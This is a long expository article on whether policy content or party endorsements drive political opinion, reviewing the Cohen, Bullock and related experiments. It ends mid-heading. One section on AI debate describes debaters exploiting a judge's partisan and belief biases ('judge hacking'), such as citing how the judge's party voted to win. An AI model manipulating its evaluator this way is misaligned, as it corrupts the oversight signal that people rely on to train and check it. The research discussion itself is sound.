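# Whether Dense Argument Overrides Party Endorsements in Political Judgment

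## What are party cues and policy arguments, and what would it mean for one to override the other?

Voters rarely have time to study every policy they have an opinion on, and many look to where the parties stand. A *party cue* is a statement that a party or its leader supports or opposes a policy. As Ferrari describes in *Does Informing Partisans About Partisan Bias Reduce Partisan Bias?* (2026), people who identify with a party tend to back a policy when they learn that their party (the *in-party*) endorses it. They tend to turn against it when they learn that their party opposes it or that the other party (the *out-party*) supports it.

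Many accounts of democracy expect citizens to judge policies by their content and choose a party accordingly. A citizen who follows a party cue starts with the party and judges the policy by the party's position. In 2003 the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen reported experiments in which the cue moved students' opinions more than the policy's content did. Bullock (2011), in *Elite Influence on Public Opinion in an Informed Electorate*, gave a much larger sample far more to read and found the opposite. The dispute now bears on *AI debate*, a method in which two AI systems argue opposing answers to a question and a judge, human or AI, picks the winner. If the question is political, the judge may follow the arguments, the party cue, or some mixture of the two.

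### One bill, three kinds of information

For his experiments, Bullock wrote newspaper stories about an invented Wisconsin bill, HB 593, that would change Medicaid, the US public health insurance program for people on low incomes. In one version, the bill expands the program. The full texts are in his *Online Appendix to "Party Cues and Policy in an Informed Electorate"* (2011).

*Policy content* is the bill's provisions and their immediate consequences. A single parent of two could earn up to $2,184 a month and still qualify, up from $1,334. Co-payments of 50 cents to $3 a visit would disappear. About 23,700 children would gain coverage.

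The clearest party cue comes near the top of the story, in a sentence saying that 80 of 89 House Democrats voted for the bill and 62 of 69 House Republicans voted against it. Party labels on the governor, the opponents and individual legislators repeat the cue further down. Bullock gave other readers a version with the party names swapped and the same provisions.

An *argument* is a reason or evidence offered for or against a policy whose content is fixed. Supporters of HB 593 argue that it protects disabled and elderly people. Opponents answer that it could squeeze school funding and raise taxes, and note that Medicaid's cost nearly tripled in a dozen years. One legislator points out that the state pays her $493.50 a month for driving to the Capitol, so any three legislators collect more in gas money than the old limit let a family of three earn.

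Content and argument overlap. The figure of 23,700 children can describe a policy's consequences in a news report and serve as an argument for or against the policy in a speech. When Bullock changed the expansion to a cut, he also had to reverse the arguments, because a cut can't be defended on the grounds that it extends coverage. An experiment that varies content therefore usually varies some of the argument too.

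### Changing the policy and changing the case for it

Experiments that compare the effects of party cues and policy usually vary the policy itself. Bullock's *Online Appendix* lists eleven earlier articles reporting experiments that varied a party cue together with something else. Six of those designs allow an estimate of how much the policy mattered, and five of the six changed what a policy did or what a candidate stood for. The exception, a 2009 study by Adam Berinsky, held the proposal constant (US military intervention in South Korea) and varied the reasons for intervening and the likely casualties.

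A debate is much closer to Berinsky's design. Two debaters arguing over HB 593 cannot change the bill, only what the judge believes about its effects or which effects the judge cares about most. This is harder than it may seem from the content experiments. A reader who wants poor families to have insurance will rate an expansion high and a cut low without any persuasion. A large effect of content shows that readers notice what a policy does, but it is weak evidence that a good argument would win them over to a policy they initially disliked.

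To measure an argument's effect, researchers need experiments that hold the policy constant and vary the argument. *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues* (2023) reports one such experiment, which used 48 persuasive messages on 24 policy issues and opposing cues from Donald Trump or Joe Biden.

### Outweigh, weaken, cancel

People use "override" for at least three different results. Information, whether content or argument, *outweighs* the party cue if it moves opinion more than the cue does. It *weakens* the cue if the cue moves opinion less with the information than without it. It *cancels* the cue if the cue no longer moves opinion at all when the information is present.

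A standard equation keeps the three apart:

opinion = b0 + b1(cue) + b2(information) + b3(cue × information)

Suppose that "cue" is 1 when a reader's in-party supports the bill and 0 when it opposes the bill, and that "information" is 1 when the reader sees strong arguments for the bill and 0 when the reader sees no arguments. Then b0 is the average opinion of readers whose party opposes the bill and who see no arguments. The coefficient b1 is the effect of the cue on readers who see no arguments, and b2 is the effect of the arguments on readers whose party opposes the bill. The coefficient b3 is the change in the cue's effect when readers see the arguments.

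Outweighing depends on how b2 compares with b1. Weakening means that b3 is negative when b1 is positive, and cancelling means that b1 + b3 = 0. An interaction does not affect the comparison of b2 with b1. Averaged over equal groups, the arguments have an effect of b2 + b3/2 and the cue has an effect of b1 + b3/2, so the difference between them is still b2 − b1.

Here is an invented result for HB 593, with average support on a scale from 1 to 7:

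| | In-party opposes | In-party supports | Effect of cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| No arguments | 3.4 | 4.0 | 0.6 |
| Strong case for the bill | 4.4 | 5.0 | 0.6 |
| Effect of arguments | 1.0 | 1.0 | |

The arguments have a larger effect than the cue, 1.0 point against 0.6, but they do not weaken it. The cue's effect is 0.6 points in both rows, so b3 is zero. If the bottom-right figure were 4.7 instead of 5.0, the arguments would have halved the cue's effect, and if it were 4.4, they would have eliminated it.

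In *Have we become too partisan to be swayed?*, Rand describes an additive pattern in which partisans treated the cue and the argument as "two separate pieces of evidence" and combined them. When b3 is zero, neither the cue nor the argument changes the other's effect. A negative b3 is also symmetrical. In Wendy Rahn's 1993 study, for example, changing political candidates' stands on issues mattered less to people who also knew the candidates' parties. This result could be described as the label weakening the effect of the content or the content weakening the effect of the label, because the coefficient would be the same.

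Information can also weaken a cue without outweighing it. Suppose support in the two cue conditions is 3.0 and 5.0 without arguments, and 3.5 and 4.5 after a debate in which both sides argue well. The debate has cut the cue's effect from two points to one, but average support is still 4.0. An evenly matched debate might well produce this result, since each side's arguments offset the other's. A researcher who asked only whether the debate outweighed the cue would conclude that the debate had no effect.

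Testing whether information weakens the effect of a party cue requires a group of readers who get the cue without the information. Bullock's first experiment had no such group because everyone read a full article, in one of six versions. It can therefore show whether content has a larger effect than the cue, but not whether a full article weakens the cue's effect.

Two theories of why people follow cues predict different values of b3. In the first, which psychologists call heuristic processing, people care about a policy's content but don't know it, so they infer it from who supports the policy. Telling them the content should then make the cue less useful, and b3 should be negative. In the second, motivated reasoning, the cue makes people want to side with their party. More information might then leave the cue as strong as before, since motivated readers can use it to find objections to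 the other side. Tappin and McKay (2026), in *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information*, found that policy information did weaken the cue. The title of the NOMIS Foundation's news item on the study, *Policy over party*, suggests that policy information outweighed the cue, though the result is about the cue weakening.

### Percent of the scale

Researchers measure opinion on scales of different lengths, so an effect of half a point can be large in one study and trivial in another. Dividing the effect by the range of the scale makes the results easier to compare. In Bullock's example, a shift of one category on a five-category scale is 100 × 1/(5 − 1) = 25 percent of the range. A scale from 1 to 7 has six steps, so one point is about 17 percent. In the invented table above, the cue shifts opinion by 10 percent of the scale and the arguments shift it by 17 percent.

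On this measure, Berinsky's respondents moved by 12 to 22 percent when both parties went from opposing the intervention to supporting it, and by 5 to 12 percent when the reasons and casualty rates changed. The party cue therefore had the larger effect in the only one of the six designs that held the proposal fixed. However, agreement between the parties is a stronger signal than a split, and the parties split on most political questions.

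Expressing effects as a percentage of the scale adjusts only for differences in scale length. It doesn't adjust for the size of the intervention. Reversing a cue, from in-party support to in-party opposition, is a bigger intervention than adding a cue where there was none, and a switch from expanding Medicaid to cutting it is bigger than a small change in co-payments. The effects also depend on the issue, so no single number can establish whether party or policy content is stronger in general. In a 2008 study, Kevin Arceneaux varied a candidate's party and his stand on an issue. The stand moved people's desire to see the candidate win by 4 percent on one issue and 28 percent on another, while the party moved it by 17 or 27 percent. Party therefore had the larger effect on the first issue but not on the second.

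### AI debate and its judge

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on tasks too complicated for a person to judge directly. Such systems are commonly trained by rewarding behavior that people rate highly, which fails once the raters can no longer tell a good answer from a bad one. In a debate, two systems each answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The scheme depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. For example, if one system recommends a vacation in Bali, its opponent can object that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time, and the first can reply that expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge has to follow only this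 dispute and can ignore everything else about Bali.

Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which one AI argues for an assigned answer while the judge questions it. The first experiment used images of handwritten digits. Language models now debate in ordinary prose, and *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports on using debate to train them.

The judge's verdict is the training signal, so debaters can learn to use any habit of the judge. Irving and colleagues proved that with perfect play and a suitable judge, debate can answer any question in PSPACE, a very broad class of problems, whereas the same kind of judge working directly can answer only those in NP, whose answers one can check quickly. But the proof lets the designer choose a judge to fit the problem, which isn't possible with voters. Irving and colleagues also worried about *belief bias*,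 the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already agrees with its conclusion. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) describes debate as an amplifier that could make a strong judge better and a biased one worse, and lists in-group bias among the relevant human failings. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) say the ideal judge has neutral prior beliefs, but they think real evaluators are unlikely to meet that ideal. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, call debaters' exploitation of such biases "judge hacking". A debater rewarded only for winning has an incentive to mention how the judge's party voted on HB 593 if that helps it win.

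When a question has an answer key, researchers can count a judge's wrong verdicts, then train or replace the judge. Most debate experiments have used such questions, as Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) note in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*. Their own study used moral and other subjective questions, for which they could not compute accuracy. The question of whether Wisconsin should pass HB 593 has no answer key, because the answer depends on how much weight a person gives to health coverage against school budgets. A question of strategy, such as whether a party should use its majority on the bill, also lacks one when the outcome will arrive long after the verdict and nobody will see what the alternative would have brought. A judge who followed the arguments could return the same verdict as a judge who followed the party, so the verdict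 alone would not show which of the two a judge had followed.

A partial check is still possible. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* discusses an experiment in which employers received otherwise identical résumés under white-sounding or African American-sounding names. Nobody knows which applicants deserved an interview, but most people would agree that the name should not affect the decision. A political debate can be tested in the same way, by keeping the transcript, swapping which party supports the bill, and seeing whether the verdict changes. A changed verdict would be less clearly a mistake than in the résumé experiment, because an opinion based on a cue need not be wrong, as Ferrari notes, and a party's support can give a voter real information about a bill. No published experiment appears to have made that swap inside an AI debate, so any forecast of how a partisan judge would respond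 has to rely on studies of people reading news stories and persuasive messages, and on debates about other subjects.

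## What did the original "party over policy" experiments find?

Cohen's *Party Over Policy* (2003) reported four studies in which university students with strong political views read a news story about a welfare proposal and said whether they supported it. In some versions, the students' own party backed a plan that went against their ideology, or the opposing party backed one that suited it. On average, the students sided with their party.

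### A generous plan and a harsh one

For the first study, Cohen recruited 79 students based on a survey they had filled in earlier in the term. The 48 liberals were strong Democrats who favored welfare, and the 31 conservatives were strong Republicans who generally opposed it. The students thought the study was about memory for current events and expected a test on what they read.

The generous version of the plan paid almost $800 a month to a family with one child, plus $200 for each additional child. It also provided full medical insurance, food stamps, day care, job training and two years of college tuition, and lasted up to eight years. The stringent version paid $250 a month, plus $50 for each additional child, with partial medical insurance and a lifetime limit of 18 months. According to Cohen, no actual US program was more generous than the first or harsher than the second.

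In half of the stories, 95 percent of House Democrats and 10 percent of House Republicans supported the plan. The other half reversed the figures. Each story also quoted a politician from each party. Students then rated the plan from 1 (extremely opposed) to 7 (extremely in favor). Cohen excluded seven students, five for misremembering the story badly and two for guessing the study's purpose, which left 72.

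Liberals gave the plan an average rating of 5.46 when Democrats backed it and 3.15 when Democrats opposed it. Conservatives gave it 5.49 when Republicans backed it and 2.69 when Republicans opposed it. The party's position therefore shifted liberals' ratings by nearly 40 percent of the scale and conservatives' ratings by 47 percent. Cohen wrote that once readers knew the parties' positions, the persuasive effect of the content "was reduced to nil".

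The averages for each version of the story do not support "nil":

| | Generous plan | Stringent plan | Generous minus stringent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals, Democrats in favor | 5.22 | 5.70 | −0.48 |
| Liberals, Republicans in favor | 3.75 | 2.55 | +1.20 |
| Conservatives, Democrats in favor | 2.38 | 3.00 | −0.62 |
| Conservatives, Republicans in favor | 6.13 | 4.86 | +1.27 |

Cohen tested the effect of content by comparing how liberals and conservatives responded to the plan's generosity. Averaged over the two cues, generosity raised the rating by similar amounts in both groups, 0.36 points among liberals and 0.33 among conservatives. These averages are small because they combine larger effects in opposite directions. When Republicans endorsed the plan, both groups preferred the generous version by more than a point, about 21 percent of the scale. When Democrats endorsed it, both groups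 tended to prefer the stringent version, although that difference was only marginally significant.

Cohen had not predicted this pattern and offered several possible explanations. People may like moderates better than extremists, or they may think harder about a position they did not expect. They may also trust a party more when it speaks against its usual bias, in which case the plan's content affected how much weight they gave the endorsement. Under any of these explanations, the students noticed what the plan did and used it in their judgments, though not in the way their ideology would predict. Conservatives, for example, gave their highest rating to the most generous welfare plan in the country when Republicans supported it.

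The party cue still had a larger effect than the policy's content. The *Online Appendix to "Party Cues and Policy in an Informed Electorate"* puts the effect of changing the plan in Cohen's studies at 15 to 21 percent of the scale and the effect of reversing the cue at 25 to 43 percent. Each figure in the table is based on an average of nine students, so none is precise on its own.

### Readers who saw no party cue

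The first study had no group that read about the plan without a party cue. Cohen added one in the second study, which used 54 liberals. Those who saw no mention of the parties preferred the generous plan to the stringent one, 4.75 to 3.31. With cues, the preference reversed, and liberals rated the stringent plan 5.00 when Democrats backed it and the generous plan 3.20 when Republicans backed it. Students who considered themselves knowledgeable about welfare followed the cue as much as those who didn't.

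The cue might have worked by shifting the students' sense of what counts as generous. A liberal who learns that Democrats want $250 a month might assume that Republicans want even less. In the third study, Cohen therefore showed 31 conservative students both plans side by side, with slightly less extreme terms, and dropped three who suspected that the story was fake. Without cues, the conservatives preferred the stringent plan, 4.71 to 3.00. When they read that Republicans supported the generous plan and Democrats the stringent one, they preferred the generous plan, 5.00 to 3.57.

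Cohen took the reversals to mean that students who knew the parties' positions gave no weight to content. The second and third studies can't establish that, because whenever a party cue appeared, Republicans backed the generous plan and Democrats backed the stringent one. If liberals in the second study had kept their full 1.44-point preference for the generous plan, but added 1.69 points for a Democratic endorsement and subtracted 1.55 for a Republican one, their ratings would have averaged 5.00 for the stringent plan and 3.20 for the generous one, as Cohen observed. Those averages are equally consistent with liberals giving content no weight.

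Telling the two apart requires a generous plan with Democratic support and a stringent plan with Republican support. Cohen left these combinations out of the second study because he expected ratings to bunch at the ends of the scale. The first study included them, and liberals gave the generous plan 5.22 with Democratic support, slightly less than they gave the stringent plan with the same support. If content had kept its full weight, they would have rated the generous plan much higher. This suggests that an in-party endorsement removes the usual influence of ideology, but the evidence comes from about two dozen liberals and fifteen conservatives.

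In the second study, changing the plan moved liberals by 24 percent of the scale when they saw no party cue. Adding a cue moved them by 26 percent in one direction and 28 percent in the other. Cohen noted that content without a cue had as large an effect as the cue did.

### Did the cue stop people from reading?

If party cues work as a shortcut, people who see one should read less carefully. Cohen tested this in the third study by asking the conservatives how closely they had read, giving them three minutes to list their thoughts about the plans, and having them write down everything they remembered.

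| | No party cue | Party cue |
|---|---|---|
| Reported reading effort (1 to 7) | 5.85 | 6.29 |
| Thoughts listed | 7.50 | 6.46 |
| Policy details recalled | 10.14 | 9.82 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. Students whose thoughts favored a plan tended to rate it more highly, and this link was no weaker when they had seen a cue. Cohen concluded that they had read and thought about the plans but still sided with their party.

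The conclusion is plausible, but a comparison of 14 people with 14 others will usually miss any difference smaller than about one standard deviation. The students also expected a memory test, which gave them a reason to read closely regardless of the cue. The measures do rule out the idea that the cue works only on people who haven't taken in the policy, because the students in the third study remembered about ten details each and their preferences still reversed.

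Cohen had also expected the cue to make the students' thoughts more favorable to the plan their party supported. It didn't, which left the third study without an explanation of how the cue worked. He suspected that three minutes had been too short to list thoughts about two plans.

### One program, two descriptions of it

In the fourth study, 49 liberal students read about a single program that offered job training and guaranteed work to people on welfare. The story was laid out like an article from *The Economist*, and some versions included a party cue saying that Democrats opposed the program and Republicans supported it. Support was 4.97 among students who didn't see the cue and 3.67 among those who did, a difference of 22 percent of the scale. The students then wrote editorials that they believed would go to a campus policy institute. Of those who didn't see the cue, 76 percent wrote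 in favor of the program, while 71 percent of the other group wrote against it.

The two groups also described the program differently. Students who saw no cue imagined it helping poor people to "find employment and support themselves", while many of those who saw the cue wrote that it would "dump beneficiaries into menial labor". Coders who didn't know which story each student had read found a mainly harsh picture of the program in 54 percent of the editorials by students who saw the cue and in 16 percent of the others. Students who saw the cue also favored direct help for the needy in their editorials, while the others balanced it against personal responsibility.

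Cohen argued that people use a party's position to judge whether a policy fits their values, and then fill in the facts to match. Three measures together statistically explained the whole effect of the cue: how conservative the program seemed, how favorable the students' thoughts were, and which values they stressed. But Cohen measured these without varying them, so students who first sided with their party and then looked for reasons would have produced the same correlations.

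The account also depends on readers having facts to fill in. The story left them free to imagine good jobs or bad ones. Cohen expected the cue to have less effect on how students judged the parts of the program that left nothing to imagine, and the results mostly matched. The cue did not change how they evaluated the program's mandatory participation or its projected economic benefits, though it did make them more negative about its tax incentive for employers. If he is right about the process, the cue should have less effect when a story spells out more of the policy.

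The article comes closest to testing the effect of argument in a footnote to the fourth study. Some students read a case for the program that appealed to economic and ethical principles, and others read scientific evidence that it worked. Students who learned that Democrats opposed the program thought the appeals to principle were weak, while those who weren't given this cue thought they were strong. Both groups found the scientific evidence equally strong. Yet the kind of argument did not detectably affect support for the program, and Cohen inferred that participants "ignored or discounted recognizably strong arguments" that contradicted their party.

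That inference goes too far. Among students who saw no cue, the scientific evidence was no more persuasive than the appeals to principle, so it had no advantage for the cue to remove. Every student read some argument for the program, so the study can't show how much arguments helped. The sample was also small, with 49 people split into four groups. The more useful finding may be that liberals could recognize strong evidence for a program their party opposed, even though this did not increase their support for it.

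### What the students said had moved them

In every study, the students denied that party had much influence on their opinions. In the first study, they rated influences on their attitude from 1 to 7. They gave the details of the proposal 5.71 and their philosophy of government 5.88. They gave the beliefs of the typical Democrat or Republican 3.25, about the same as their personal experience with people on welfare.

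Cohen also compared students who had seen a cue with students who hadn't. If the first group knew that the cue had moved them, they should have rated party as more influential than the second group did. The ratings were 3.46 with the cue and 2.91 without it in the second study, 3.36 and 2.85 in the third, and 3.69 and 3.17 in the fourth. Cohen reported each difference as a null result because none was significant. But ratings were about half a point higher with the cue in all three studies and in a further small experiment (3.43 against 2.87), so the students seem to have been faintly aware of its influence.

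Students showed little awareness that the party cue influenced them. In the fourth study, those who saw the cue credited the program's details with more influence on their opinion than other students did (6.00 against 5.19). Yet the students readily saw party influence in other people, rating it on average 5.24 for fellow Democrats and 5.61 for Republicans. Asking the judge of a political debate what decided the verdict would therefore be a poor way to detect the influence of a party cue.

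### The politicians' quotations

In the first two studies, the party cue included arguments as well as a vote count. When Democrats backed the plan, the story quoted a Democrat saying that it would "lighten the financial burden of the poor" and a Republican calling it "too costly". When Republicans backed it, a Democrat dismissed it as "only a band-aid effort" and a Republican praised it for preserving the work ethic.

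The quotations depended on which party supported the plan, not on its contents. Some students therefore read a Republican's complaint about the cost of a plan paying $250 a month, and others read a Democrat's complaint that the most generous plan in the country was a band-aid. Anyone who believed the politicians would have thought the Democratic plan was more generous, and the Republican plan less generous, than the figures implied. So some of the effect Cohen attributed to party may have been a response to the arguments, or to misleading hints about content. Bullock later avoided this problem by keeping the arguments the same when he swapped the party names.

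To address this difficulty, Cohen ran a further experiment with 29 liberals and left out the quotations. All of them read about the generous plan, but only some were told that Democrats opposed it. To encourage candid answers, he had them seal their unsigned questionnaires in envelopes. Support was 5.20 without the cue and 4.07 with it, a drop of 1.13 points, or 19 percent of the scale.

In the second study, where the cue came with quotations, the matching drop was 1.55 points, from 4.75 to 3.20. Taken at face value, the bare cue had about three quarters of the effect of the cue with quotations. But the two drops differ by only 0.42 points, and the test statistics in the article imply a standard error of about half a point for that difference. The quotations might have contributed nothing, or much more than a quarter of the effect.

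A bare party cue clearly moved opinion, but it brought liberals only to the middle of the scale, whereas the cue with quotations brought them to mild opposition. The 1.13-point drop was also smaller than the 1.44-point shift among liberals when the plan changed in the second study. Because Cohen used only the generous plan here, the experiment doesn't show whether a vote count alone would make liberals prefer a harsh plan to a generous one.

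### Larger experiments on the same design

No direct replication of Cohen's studies appears to exist. FORRT's online atlas of replication attempts covers 137 studies from the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*, which published Cohen's work, but his is not among them. The atlas may be incomplete, so this is weak evidence. Cohen did repeat parts of his own work. Thirteen conservatives who saw no party cue preferred the stringent plan, as he expected, and a side-by-side version of the second study again found an effect of party among liberals, though with even fewer people than the original.

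The closest outside test is by Smith, Ratliff and Nosek (2012), in *Rapid Assimilation*, who gave online volunteers a news article about a generous and a stringent welfare plan and varied which party proposed which. Their two studies had 732 and 621 participants, including independents. Participants stated their preference on a seven-point scale from −3 to +3, on which positive numbers favor the generous plan:

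| | Democrats propose the generous plan | Republicans propose the generous plan |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats, first study | 1.48 | 0.91 |
| Republicans, first study | −1.06 | −0.49 |
| Democrats, second study | 1.45 | 1.12 |
| Republicans, second study | −1.79 | −0.89 |

Smith and colleagues describe this as replicating Cohen, and they did find a party effect. Swapping the parties shifted the preferences of both Democrats and Republicans in both studies, by 6 to 15 percent of the scale, or 0.2 to 0.5 standard deviations. In Cohen's first study, where students rated one plan at a time, the shift was more than two standard deviations. The reversal did not replicate. Democrats still preferred the generous plan when Republicans proposed it, and Republicans still preferred the stringent plan when Democrats proposed it.

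In these experiments, content clearly outweighed the party cue. The average of the two figures in each row of the table measures how far people leaned toward a plan because of its content, and half the difference between them measures how far they leaned toward it because of its party. The content effect is roughly three to eight times as large as the party effect.

Party had about twice as large an effect on a timed word-sorting task, which measures how readily people associate each plan with good or bad, as it had on stated preferences. In the second study, Republicans did reverse on this task, favoring whichever plan their party had proposed. Smith and colleagues suggest that people partly correct for party when they state a preference. Their participants, like Cohen's, said policy details mattered much more to them than party, and nearly 40 percent said party had not influenced them at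 all.

Cohen chose students from the ends of the political spectrum, while Smith and colleagues took anyone who identified with a party. But strong partisans usually have strong ideologies as well as strong loyalties, so choosing them wouldn't obviously strengthen the cue's effect, and Cohen found no sign that more extreme students followed the cue more. Chance probably played a part too, since statistically significant results from small samples tend to exaggerate the true effect.

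*Motivated Independence?* (Hawkins and Nosek, 2012) used similar articles to study people who call themselves independents. One experiment, on welfare, drew more than 1,800 volunteers, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Will the Real Independents Please Stand Up?*, and a second was about special education. Independents whose speed on a sorting task suggested they leaned toward one party preferred the welfare plan that fitted that party's ideology, and they also preferred whichever plan the party proposed.

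Another weakness is that Cohen tested only one issue, welfare, and party may matter more there than on other subjects. *American liberals and conservatives (mostly) respond the same to party cues* reports four preregistered experiments, each with more than 1,200 people, that address a similar complaint about earlier research. Liberals and conservatives responded to cues about equally in most comparisons, as they had in Cohen's first study. But these experiments tested only endorsements, so they don't show how party compares with policy content on other issues.

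Cohen acknowledged limits to party influence, writing that liberals might well resist a Democratic plan to abolish all welfare. He defended his comparison by arguing that his two plans differed enormously by real-world standards, while the party cue was only a few sentences long. But the policy content was also brief. His articles had 4 to 11 paragraphs, of which one or two described the policy, compared with ten of sixteen in Bullock's.

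## What happens when readers get a full article about the policy?

Bullock used his roughly 640-word story on HB 593 to compare the effect of reversing the policy with the effect of reversing the parties' positions on it. Averaged over Democrats and Republicans, the policy had more than twice the effect of the party cue in both of his experiments. In the second experiment, however, the policy had a larger effect than the cue among Democrats but a smaller one among Republicans.

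### Two bills and three accounts of the vote

Bullock modeled his story on a 2005 Associated Press report about Medicaid cuts in Missouri. Half of the participants in the first experiment read that the Wisconsin House had voted to extend coverage to nearly 100,000 people, and the other half read that it had voted to take coverage away from nearly 100,000. The cut mirrored the expansion: it tightened eligibility, raised co-payments and ended services such as dental care.

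A third of the readers saw no party labels. In their version, the bill's main critic chaired a nonprofit called Residents for Responsible Government, and the legislator who complained about gas money was an independent. In the other versions, the critic was a Democrat or Republican on the House Budget Committee. The vote was 87 to 71 in every version, so all readers knew that the bill was contested, and the party labels added only which party was on which side. In the labeled versions, 90 percent of one party and 10 percent of the other voted for the bill, a split about as lopsided as the 95 and 10 percent in Cohen's first study.

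The 1,234 Democrats and 1,239 Republicans rated the changes from 1 to 7. Reversing the parties' positions moved ratings by an average of 0.65 points, or 11 percent of the scale, while reversing the policy moved them by 1.68 points, or 28 percent. Bullock averaged the size of each shift regardless of direction, because a vote that raises Democrats' ratings of a bill lowers Republicans' ratings, and the two shifts would otherwise offset each other.

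The table shows the ratings behind these averages, reconstructed from regression coefficients in the *Online Appendix*. They are for a reader at the midpoint of the scale for *need for cognition*, a questionnaire measure of how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. Each figure is based on about 200 people, compared with nine in Cohen's first study.

| | Cut | Expansion |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats, no party cue | 2.3 | 4.9 |
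| Democrats, Democratic legislators in favor | 2.3 | 4.9 |
| Democrats, Republican legislators in favor | 2.1 | 4.5 |
| Republicans, no party cue | 2.9 | 3.6 |
| Republicans, Democratic legislators in favor | 2.6 | 3.5 |
| Republicans, Republican legislators in favor | 3.3 | 4.5 |

Cohen's liberals had preferred a stringent plan with Democratic backing to a generous one without it. But Bullock's Democrats preferred the more generous policy by a wide margin, rating an expansion that their party opposed at 4.5 and a cut that it supported at 2.3.

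Democratic readers preferred the expansion by about two and a half points whether the story left the parties out, said Democrats supported it, or said they opposed it. Guesses about party therefore don't seem to explain the effect of content when the story has no party labels. Readers of that version may have guessed that Democrats were behind the expansion, but if such guesses had produced the preference, a clear statement that Republicans were behind it should have removed much of the preference.

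Republicans also preferred the expansion to the cut in all three conditions. They gave their highest rating to an expansion that Republicans supported, just as Cohen's conservatives had given theirs to a generous welfare plan with Republican support. On average, changing the policy moved Republicans' ratings by about 1.0 point, and changing the party cue moved them by about 0.8. Among Democrats, the effects were 2.6 and 0.3 points. Democrats therefore accounted for most of the gap between the policy's effect and the cue's effect in the first experiment.

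### A second experiment, with smaller changes

The second experiment had 3,713 participants. Bullock dropped the versions in which Democrats supported the bill and added milder versions of both policies. The mild expansion gave coverage to nearly 10,000 people and raised the monthly income limit for a single parent of two from $1,334 to $1,618, compared with $2,184 under the original expansion. It also lowered co-payments to a maximum of $2, while the original eliminated them.

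The second experiment had no version in which Democrats supported the bill, so Bullock could not measure the effect of reversing the cue. He could measure only the effect of adding one, by comparing readers who learned that Democrats opposed the bill and Republicans supported it with readers who saw no labels. To estimate the effect of a full reversal, he multiplied this effect by 1.55, a ratio apparently taken from the first experiment, and got 0.52 points, or 9 percent of the scale. That implies that adding the cue moved opinion by about a third of a point. Reversing the policy, which he measured directly, moved it by 1.24 points, or 21 percent. The multiplier is a guess about how the first experiment carries over to the second, but the policy would still have the larger effect unless the multiplier were at least about 3.7.

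The two parties differed more sharply this time:

| | Reversing the policy | Reversing the cue (estimated) |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 2.19 points (37%) | 0.31 points (5%) |
| Republicans | 0.30 points (5%) | 0.73 points (12%) |

Bullock's overall figures are the midpoints between the two rows, so they weight the parties equally even though 62 percent of the participants were Republicans. Weighting every participant equally would lower the effect of the policy to about 1.0 point and raise the effect of the cue to about 0.6. The policy would still have the larger effect, but neither party's readers matched this average.

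### Why the policy moved Republicans so little

Republicans slightly preferred the expansion to the cut (by 0.30 points in the table), contrary to their party's usual position. An average this close to zero could mean that Republicans paid no attention to the bill, but it could also hide strong preferences in opposite directions.

Republicans' ratings of the policy varied with their need for cognition, or how much they enjoy thinking. In a regression that controlled for how closely people had read, Republicans at the bottom of the scale rated the expansion 1.2 points above the cut, and those at the top rated it about 0.7 points below. The pattern was similar in the first experiment. Among Republicans who saw no cue, those at the bottom of the scale rated the expansion 1.8 points above the cut, and those at the top rated it about half a point below. Bullock interprets this to mean that the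 most thoughtful Republicans are the most likely to share their party leaders' views. Among Democrats, those who enjoyed thinking more favored the expansion over the cut more strongly.

Age looked like another explanation in the first experiment, but the pattern did not recur in the second. In the first, Republicans over 55 preferred the expansion by 0.72 points and those under 30 by only 0.07, which made sense because older people need more health care. In the second, older Republicans were, if anything, slightly less keen on the expansion.

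Comparing average effects favors the party cue when a policy divides the party's voters. A statement that Republicans support a bill moves most Republicans in the same direction, but the bill's provisions attract some and repel others, and these opposite reactions cancel out in the average. The 0.30 points therefore measure how far Republicans agreed about the policy, and may greatly understate how much it influenced each of them.

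### The direction of the change mattered more than its size

Bullock found that whether a bill added 10,000 or 100,000 people to Medicaid had little effect on readers' ratings, while whether it expanded or cut the program had a large effect. This complicates the idea that content was so influential because the article was long and detailed. If readers had been weighing the numbers, they should have reacted more strongly to larger changes.

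Some readers may have missed the difference between the mild and the large expansion. Both articles opened with the same sentence, which promised coverage for "tens of thousands of low-income residents", and the figure of 10,000 came several paragraphs later. Others may have noticed the difference but not cared, because they support or oppose Medicaid on principle. In either case, much of the effect of content probably came from one fact, whether the bill expanded or cut Medicaid, which the article repeated throughout. A much shorter article might have worked nearly as well, but Bullock did not test one, so his experiments don't show that the length was necessary.

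### What readers remembered

After participants read the article, Bullock asked them three multiple-choice questions: whether the bill would expand or reduce benefits, how much a single parent of two could earn and still qualify, and how many people in Wisconsin received Medicaid. He corrected the scores for lucky guesses. If 75 percent of people correctly answer a question with two options, the 25 percent who got it wrong were presumably guessing, and another 25 percent presumably guessed right, which leaves 50 percent who knew the answer.

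By the corrected scores from the first experiment, most readers knew the direction of the bill and most knew the income limit, though a large minority missed each. Almost nobody remembered the number of recipients. Most readers therefore could not have answered all three questions without guessing, even though they had read an article containing the answers minutes earlier.

Bullock thought the effect of content might have been larger if people had used all of the information. This is most plausible for the bill's direction, since someone who doesn't know whether a bill expands or cuts Medicaid can hardly respond to the difference. If, hypothetically, 70 percent of readers knew the direction and only they reacted to it, the average effect of 1.68 points would mean an effect of 2.4 points among those readers. A larger effect is less plausible for the other two facts, given how little the size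 of the change mattered. People can also form an opinion from a fact and then forget it, so a failed memory test doesn't prove that the information had no influence.

The first sample had too few people with little schooling, and only 456 had no education beyond high school. This doesn't seem to explain why content outweighed party endorsements, because the policy moved people without further education by 2.27 points and everyone else by 1.54. In the second experiment, the gap was only 0.14 points and could easily have been chance, but the less educated readers did not respond less to content in either experiment.

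### Did the cue cut thought short?

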